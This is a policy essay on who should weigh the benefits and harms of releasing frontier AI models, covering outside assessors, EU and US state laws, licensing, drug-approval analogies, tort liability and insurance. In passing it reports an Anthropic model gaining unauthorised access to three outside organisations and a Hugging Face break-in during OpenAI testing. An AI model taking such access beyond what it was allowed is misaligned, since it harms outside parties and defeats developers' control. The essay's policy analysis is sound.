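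If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The committee will also receive the complete report. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page critical of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The committee may still rule against management, but its members are probably familiar with the company's interests.

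### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outsider with good access can add. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR had read the confidential version of the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic was less certain than in the public version that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the confidential version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

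The difference matters because a doubling can oblige Anthropic to bring in outside reviewers. Anthropic had presented a borderline result as a fairly clear one, and nobody who read only the public version could have known.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone worried about how fast AI is advancing. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

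Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. This matters more because METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another competent assessor might have read the same files and reached a different conclusion. Having two assessors examine the files separately would give the public some idea of how much the verdict depended on the assessor, without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

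### Benefits are outside the mandate

None of these assessors has a mandate to judge a model's benefits or to decide whether they outweigh its harms. METR says its mission is to publish evidence about capabilities, risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. The pilots at OpenAI concern alignment, monitoring and safeguards. METR's reviews of the February and August Risk Reports each examined a section on a single threat, not the risk-benefit determination.

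Checking only the risks leaves the estimated benefits unexamined. In the worked example in the first section, the net gain from releasing the model now could disappear if a major incident is more likely than estimated. It also disappears if users and the developer gain only $250 million instead of the expected $500 million. A risk assessor might catch the first error, but nobody would be checking for the second.

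Assessors could do part of this work. An assessor with access to Anthropic's records could check how many of the security flaws found with Claude have been fixed. That is a factual question, much like how many harmful actions a monitor missed, although answering it might require economists as well as AI researchers.

Experts on AI agents have no special authority to decide how many repaired flaws would make up for a given risk of sabotage, and the public has not chosen them to do so. If METR announced that a release was good for society on balance, the judgement would only have moved from one private body to another. Assessors can improve the estimates of both costs and benefits, but the case for having them value the results or make the decision is weaker.

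### Whether the company can send them away

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Dario Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR lacks those supervisors' legal authority, and Anthropic can ask it to leave.

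Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with equally close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Disclosing the ties helps readers judge the risk of bias, but it doesn't make it easier for assessors to criticise a friend's work. Such ties are hard to avoid because few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those people know each other.

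The best reply is that METR (2026) published its criticism of Anthropic's February report in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. This is evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, though it comes from one company and one assessor. It also cannot show whether an assessor that hopes to be invited back has softened a criticism before anyone outside sees it.

Assessors can also discourage companies from obstructing them. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. A company that withheld evidence or ended an assessment early could then expect bad publicity. This works only while customers, investors or lawmakers are paying attention.

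Making assessment compulsory is a more durable answer. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety framework requirements. But developers still choose the auditor, and the audit tests compliance with the law, not whether a particular release is worth its risks. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms and an overseer for auditors. These would make it harder to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one if a government, or perhaps an insurer, required developers to accept them.

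## The case for a public authority

An outside assessor can advise a developer not to release a model, but only a government can forbid the release. Supporters of a public authority want a government body to have that power because a release affects many people who never chose the developer.

A customer who distrusts OpenAI can use another company's model, but switching doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who uses OpenAI's model to steal their savings. In the worked example in the first section, repairing the model before release would cost its users and developer $100 million in forgone gains and save other people $110 million in fraud and expected incident losses. Society would be $10 million better off with the repair, but a developer that considered only itself and its customers would release the model now.

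Competition gives AI companies a reason to hurry, since a company that delays alone may lose customers to a rival with an equally risky model. A rule that bound every developer would remove this reason. But a government can bind only companies that operate or sell in its territory, and no authority can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers needed to run it.

Governments can also compel evidence. In the same summer as the Hugging Face break-in, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic gave documents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises frontier models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more. Transluce would have had to rely on the first set of documents,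 because OpenAI is free to refuse its requests.

How much fraud to tolerate in exchange for saved labour is a political question that even perfect evidence would not settle. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for a hearing, treated it as a question for legislators, asking how they should weigh the risks and what trade-offs the remedies would involve. Voters can remove legislators who answer badly. This accountability has limits, since legislators would leave individual decisions to appointed officials, and a model released in California can harm people in Kenya who cannot vote in California.

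### The licensing proposal

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea in more detail. It argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely available model, and the capabilities soon spread to other developers.

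"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) calls for governments to help set safety standards, require developers to register and report their work, and enforce the standards. Its enforcement options include a supervisory authority that could penalise violations, and licences for deployment and possibly development. Under a penalty system, a company can release its model unless the authority shows that it has broken a rule, whereas under licensing the company must satisfy the authority before release.

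The paper did not choose between these options and warned about both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. It also conceded that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

Neither the European Union nor the United States has adopted licensing. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and their safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, it has required many public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, although much of that review concerns illegal or politically sensitive content.

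### What the law requires

| Law | Who assesses the risk | Who checks | Who can stop a release | Are benefits weighed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developer | AI Office, and outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Developer; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Attorney general, if there may have been a violation | Developer | No |
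| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer | A new state office and the attorney general | Developer | No |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

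Developers can comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on catastrophic and other large-scale risks. A developer that signs the code estimates the probability and severity of each risk, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It defines tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains which safeguards each tier requires. It then allows a safety margin for mistakes and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

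Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes what would invalidate that justification. The office can ask questions or intervene, but the developer does not have to wait for its approval. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers themselves determine what level of risk is acceptable.

Developers have a lot of freedom in setting their risk limits. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the code. It suggests a cyber threshold that a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe this threshold or the accompanying safeguards, and that those safeguards might not be sufficient. Two developers could therefore follow the required steps and still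 set very different limits, leaving the AI Office to argue that one of them had been too lenient.

The code accounts for benefits only indirectly. One of its opening principles encourages safeguards that preserve useful abilities, such as those that block help with bioweapons without unduly hindering biomedical research. But the decision to proceed depends on whether the risks are acceptable. A developer doesn't have to show that the model will do any good, and great benefits wouldn't excuse an unacceptable risk.

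The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and they went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may test the limits of the EU AI Act. Lawyers quoted by Constantin say the Act doesn't apply to testing because of its research exemption. If they are right, the EU could act against a dangerous release but not against a break-in during an experiment, and the summer's harm occurred during experiments.

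EU law can be stricter about narrower tools. Some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk need a conformity assessment involving an outside body before they can go on sale, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

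California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer breaks the law if it misleads the public about catastrophic risk or ignores its own framework, but it may set a high tolerance for risk if it does so openly.

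In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends partly on the benefits of taking it, so a court might have had to consider them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

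Congress has not given any federal agency the power to block the release of a frontier model, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Government testers without a veto

Britain and the United States both have public bodies that test frontier models, but neither government set them up as regulators. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped evaluate GPT-6 Astra, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed in February 2025. Developers give it access to models by agreement, sometimes before release, and it can report its findings to them and to ministers, but it has no statutory power to demand access to a model or block its release.

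In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main government contact for testing. CAISI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, assess foreign models, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking and weapons design. Like the British institute, it advises on harm, but the developer still decides whether to deploy.

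Both institutes depend on developers' cooperation, as METR does, but they could supply a future authority with expertise.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" in the framework it proposed to governments in June 2026. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months.

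An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the models and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign one of the best. Eventually the government might conduct the evaluations itself.

Anthropic also said that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments, but it offered several options rather than a single plan. Under one option, an agency could act if a developer had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already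 in use.

To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggested that legislators might forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If a qualified evaluator with good access judged a model safe and the agency's scientists disagreed, the agency could not intervene, so the evaluator would in effect have made the decision. The test is whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, so a model expected to produce a cure for malaria would face the same limit as one that wrote slightly better advertisements.

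### How drug approval weighs benefits

US drug law goes further than any of these AI laws. A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale in 1938, a year after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 Americans. It added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mainly in other countries.

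The company, known as the sponsor, pays for the research. It first tests the drug in the laboratory and usually in animals, then submits a plan for human trials. The FDA has 30 days to halt them. Early trials mainly test safety in a few dozen people. Later trials involve hundreds and then often thousands of people, and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

The sponsor submits the results, including data on individual patients. FDA doctors, statisticians and other scientists analyse them, and inspectors may visit the trial sites. The reviewers consider how serious the disease is, how good the existing treatments are, what benefits and harms the trials showed, and whether warnings or restrictions would reduce the harms. A side effect that would be intolerable in a headache pill may be acceptable in a drug for a fatal cancer. The FDA can approve the drug for a particular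 use, impose conditions or refuse, and it can require further studies after approval.

This arrangement divides the accounting between the company and the state. The company knows the product best and supplies most of the evidence, but it has to convince officials who don't profit from the sale. A similar authority for AI might have required OpenAI to show that releasing GPT-6 Astra would help people who defend computer systems more than it helped attackers. It might also have approved the model for vetted defenders first and asked for evidence from that period before allowing general release.

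### Where the comparison fails

A drug application names a disease and a group of patients, so the FDA can begin with one use for which it can measure success, even though doctors also prescribe drugs for uses it has not approved. The developer of a frontier model cannot list every use in advance, because the same model can write software, advise on a divorce and help plan a burglary. An AI authority might have to sample the most important uses and accept that its estimate leaves out the rest.

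The people who benefit from a drug are mostly the same people who bear its risks. A cancer patient may reasonably accept nausea for a chance of living longer. With a frontier model, one person may save an hour of work while another loses her savings, so the authority would have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, which the FDA can usually avoid.

Clinical trials are poor at finding rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial that treats 3,000 patients has a 5% chance of including no case of it. If it affects one in 10,000, that chance is 74%. The FDA can find many of these effects later, as more people take the drug. But a catastrophe that a model made possible might happen only once and affect everyone, so the authority could not wait for better data. It would have to rely on arguments about how the disaster could happen and on tests of the safeguards.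 Drug reviewers can draw on decades of shared practice, whereas Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI.

A pill's formula stays the same, while a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within days. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November, so a ten-month review would have lasted longer than Astra was the company's best model.

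### Could an agency do it well?

The European unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff just before its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they cited the British institute as proof that a government can recruit well. It had hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more than the civil service normally does, recruiting faster and sending staff to California to find candidates. An agency also needs fewer experts if, like the FDA, it makes companies produce the evidence and can reject applications that don't answer its questions.

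Delay is a harder problem. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a dangerous product they approve may be on the news, while the people a delayed product would have helped may never find out. Agencies can move fast when the benefits are obvious, as the FDA did when it authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the companies applied. Deadlines and lighter review for small updates would help. So would requiring the authority to estimate the benefits lost with each month of waiting, which an authority that considered only risk would have no reason to do.

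Companies may also capture the agency, so that it serves them instead of the public. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although ten of its eleven outside advisers had voted against accepting the main favourable trial as primary evidence that it worked. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close collaboration with Biogen, the manufacturer. Licensing can also serve established companies by making it expensive to compete with them. Several contributors to the 2023 licensing paper worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and Anthropic already publishes reports much like those it wants governments to require. Anthropic's proposed spending and revenue thresholds would at least spare small developers. The risk of capture is a reason to publish the agency's reasoning and have someone else review its estimates, but today the company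 itself makes the decision and can already put its own interests first.

Political pressure may be the most serious objection to a public authority, because a government could use the power to block a model to punish its developer. It could hold back a chatbot that criticised it or rush through one made by a political ally. Drug regulators have faced political pressure too. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use against Covid after President Trump promoted it, then withdrew the authorisation in June when the evidence turned out to be poor.

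Anthropic proposes requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and letting developers challenge its decisions in an expedited court process. It also suggests that the agency might have to win a lawsuit before imposing a penalty, with temporary restrictions available if a catastrophe were imminent. These rules would make it harder to punish a company for its politics. They would be harder to apply if the agency also weighed benefits, because a judge can check whether an evaluation took place much more easily than whether an official correctly valued a million hours of saved work.

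## The case for courts and insurers

One approach from economics is to make developers pay for all the harm their models cause. That harm then becomes one of the company's own costs, so its most profitable choice is also the best one for society, and officials don't have to value a million hours of saved work before a release.

If the developer in the first section's worked example could charge its users everything the model was worth to them, and also had to pay for the harm, it would expect to make $250 million by releasing now and $260 million by repairing first. It would then choose to repair first even if no one ordered it to.

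The developer would still do the calculation, but would have a better reason to do it honestly. A company profits from convincing a regulator that the chance of a disaster is 1% when it is really 3%, but it loses by the same error if it has to pay for the disaster. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in tort law, considers liability's main advantage to be that it directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. Tort law allows injured people to sue for compensation. Weil was replying to three writers who thought it should mostly fill gaps until governments regulated.

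### Negligence and strict liability

American courts usually make people pay for accidents only if they were negligent. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor. An owner is negligent if they fail to take a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

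Suppose a monitoring system costing $3 million a year would prevent a break-in that otherwise has a 2% chance of happening and would cost its victims $400 million. The expected loss is $8 million, so a developer that leaves out the monitor is negligent. If the monitor cost $10 million, leaving it out would be reasonable, and the victims of a break-in would get nothing. Courts seldom have such exact figures, and juries mostly decide what a reasonable person would have done.

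A company can't escape liability just by copying its competitors. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer whose safeguards were as good as its rivals' could be found liable for the same reason.

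Under negligence law, a developer that takes every precaution worth its cost pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it can ignore that harm when deciding whether to release a model. Strict liability closes this gap by making the developer pay for the harm however careful it was. In the example with the $10 million monitor, a strictly liable developer would still leave the monitor out, but it would count $8 million of expected harm against the release.

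Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of someone hit by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite, who can claim compensation even if the neighbour took reasonable precautions. He thinks the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

### The risk-utility test

In product liability cases, many American courts apply a risk-utility test, which weighs the benefits of a product's design against its dangers. In California, since a 1978 case about a forklift-like loader, a plaintiff has only had to show that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can consider how likely and serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and whether it would have made the product less useful. A plaintiff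 can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

A California jury could therefore require a developer to justify its product's benefits, which the AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not require. But the jury would judge a design, not the whole release. In a case about a suicide, the jury might ask whether a chatbot should have ended a conversation about self-harm, and what other users would lose if the chatbot ended such conversations. The jurors would hear from the bereaved family but probably from none of those other users, so they might undervalue the benefits to them.

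AI companies dispute that the test applies to them. Character.AI, a chatbot company sued over a teenager's suicide, argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech and that product liability doesn't cover services or intangible ideas (George Mason University slides, 2026). In May 2025 a federal trial judge let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary, and other courts don't have to follow it.

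### When the developer's sums still come out wrong

Liability gives a developer the right incentive only if it expects to pay for the harm and can collect the benefits. Neither is certain.

The largest harms may exceed everything the developer owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. People who cause harm can't pay more than they own, so they ignore any loss beyond that and take too little care. In the earlier example of a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, a developer with $1 trillion in assets has an expected loss of only $100 million, compared with $1 billion for society. It would therefore refuse to spend $200 million on a safeguard that prevented the catastrophe entirely. The worst catastrophes might also leave no court able to collect damages.

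Victims must also prove causation. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent email may never learn which model wrote it. If she finds out, the developer can argue that the criminal would otherwise have used a competitor's model. When a chatbot user harms himself or others, the user's own decision makes causation even harder to prove. OpenAI blamed one teenager's suicide on his misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

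Some losses are too small to sue over. If the $50 million of fraud losses in the worked example fell evenly on 500,000 people, each would lose $100, much less than the cost of a lawyer. A class action can combine small claims, but only if the victims know whom to sue and their claims have enough in common.

Liability can also make a developer too cautious, because the developer can't charge for all the good its model does. A subscriber may get far more from a model than the subscription costs, and people who have never paid the developer benefit when someone uses the model to repair a security flaw. If the developer in the worked example could collect only a fifth of the gains but had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $150 million by releasing now and $60 million by repairing first. It would therefore do neither, and society would miss a net gain of $260 million.

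The best argument for keeping a negligence rule is that a court can count benefits to the public when it decides whether the developer behaved reasonably. But then the victims of a reasonable release have to bear their own losses. Strict liability with a subsidy for public benefits would compensate victims and still take those benefits into account, but somebody in government would have to estimate the benefits to set the subsidy.

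### Compulsory insurance and punitive damages

Weil proposes to address the judgment-proof problem with strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks.

Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money even if the developer went bankrupt. It would also give an outside insurer a reason to inspect the model closely, because the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk. The insurer could charge developers less if they had better safeguards. METR and Transluce examine similar evidence, but they don't lose money if they underestimate the risk.

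Insurers can run out of money too. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for an accident to the maximum insurance it could get. Kierans and colleagues point out that this arrangement helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. Insurance can't cover that harm, so he would use punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they have been taking it.

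The catastrophe in the example above carries an expected loss of $1 billion, of which the developer would pay only $100 million. Suppose the same model also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident of a related kind that does $200 million in damage. If a court would add $90 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would face an extra expected cost of $900 million, equal to the share of the catastrophe's expected loss that it would not otherwise pay.

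But the court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had not happened. It could study the accident, so it would know more than anyone did before the release. Even so, experts' estimates might differ by a factor of ten, and so would the damages based on them.

Existing law is another obstacle. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that current American law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $90 billion would be 450 times the compensation in the example.

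Developers might also work hard to prevent the small accidents that trigger the damages and do little to prevent the catastrophe. Weil conceded this in a comment on the same post. He would therefore base the damages mainly on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. That makes sense, but the court would have to estimate another uncertain quantity.

### The cases now in court

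California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company a public nuisance under state law. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Under the tugboat ruling, that would probably be a weak defense against a negligence claim, though public nuisance is a different claim.

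A public nuisance suit can address risks to the public at large, including those too thinly spread for any one victim to sue over. But Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from its allegedly risky practices. This differs from the economists' remedy because those profits could be much more or much less than the harm OpenAI did.

Other plaintiffs want courts to do some of a regulator's work. On 12 November a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Eight states had sued OpenAI in October, mainly for claiming that harmful products were safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a count over its testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*,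 2026). Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may reach different conclusions about much the same conduct.

The wrongful-death suits are closer to what the economists had in mind, because the families want to hold OpenAI liable for particular losses. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). The following February a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit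 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). One plaintiff is a father in Lebanon, who can sue in California's courts even though he can't vote for its legislators.

These cases are moving slowly. In August the San Francisco judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). That ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't make OpenAI liable. One of the San Francisco suits alleges that ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o caused a death (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)). OpenAI released that model in May 2024 and has since released several generations of newer models.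 Developers can anticipate a verdict and take more care now, but they have little idea how large the damages might be.

### What insurers cover

Until recently, most business insurance covered losses from AI by default because the policies didn't mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains why insurers are becoming uncomfortable with this "silent AI". They have little history of losses to base prices on, and one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims at once. Insurance works best when claims are independent, because then the premiums of the many customers without losses can pay for the losses of the few.

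In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest withdraws cover when generative AI injures someone, damages property or causes "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury. Another applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, according to a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

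Insurers have not settled on a standard approach to AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported in August that 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions were in force and that no "admitted" (state-licensed) insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. A month later, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). In October, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

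General liability policies cover all kinds of businesses, most of which use AI but don't develop it, so the exclusions are weak evidence of what a frontier developer could buy. Lyons compares them to the exclusions that insurers wrote for hacking losses about twenty years ago, after which a large market in separate cyber insurance developed. The same could happen with AI as insurers gather data on ordinary losses, but they can't use that data to price catastrophe cover. If a law required developers to insure against catastrophe and no insurer would sell the cover, the requirement would amount to a ban. To avoid that, the government could cap developers' liability or insure the largest losses itself, but taxpayers or victims would then bear part of the risk.

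## Whether a frontier model's benefits and harms can be estimated

An insurer that can't price a catastrophe is missing a number that an assessor, a regulator or the developer itself would need too. Other numbers in the account are easier to find, and a formula keeps them apart:

N = (B₁ − B₀) − (H₁ − H₀) − (p₁ − p₀) × L

N is the net benefit of a release compared with some alternative, the baseline. Quantities marked 1 are forecasts for the release, and those marked 0 are for the baseline. B is the benefit to everyone who gains, H is the cost of ordinary harms such as fraud, p is the probability of a catastrophe, and L is the loss if one happens. Everything except p is in dollars. A full analysis would discount future dollars and give each kind of catastrophe its own p and L.

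The choice of baseline can change the answer. In the first section's worked example, N for releasing now is $250 million if the alternative is never releasing the model, but −$10 million if the alternative is repairing it first. Developers could usually release a model later or to fewer people, so that is normally the right baseline, rather than never releasing it.

### What users gain

Economists measure a buyer's gain by consumer surplus, the difference between the most someone would pay for a product and what they do pay. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for a chatbot but would have paid up to $100 has a surplus of $80. A model's total benefit also includes the seller's profits and any gains to people who don't use the product.

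In a *Wall Street Journal* article in August 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that the consumer surplus from generative AI was roughly $97 billion in 2024. They offered American adults an online choice between keeping their access to generative AI for a month and giving it up for a sum of money, and varied the sum to work out how much people would need. The average user wanted about $98 for the month, which they converted to an annual total for 82 million users.

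They estimated the companies' American revenue from generative AI that year at about $7 billion, so revenue would have been a very poor measure of the benefit. Many users pay nothing, and many others would pay more than the price. Revenue can also overstate the gain to society. If a shop buys AI to write better advertisements and wins customers from another shop, much of its gain is the other shop's loss.

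Usage isn't a much better measure. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 as needing fewer tokens for better results, so token use could fall while benefits rise. People are also poor judges of the time they save. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to prefer experiments to surveys.

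Choice experiments also have a weakness, because people may value a product mainly for keeping up with others. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found this with TikTok in 2023. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave it for four weeks if their peers stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Some workers may also use AI mainly to keep up with others.

Collis and Brynjolfsson also measured the value of all generative AI together. Someone who lost access to one new model would still have its predecessor and competitors, so the benefit of releasing it is only its improvement over them.

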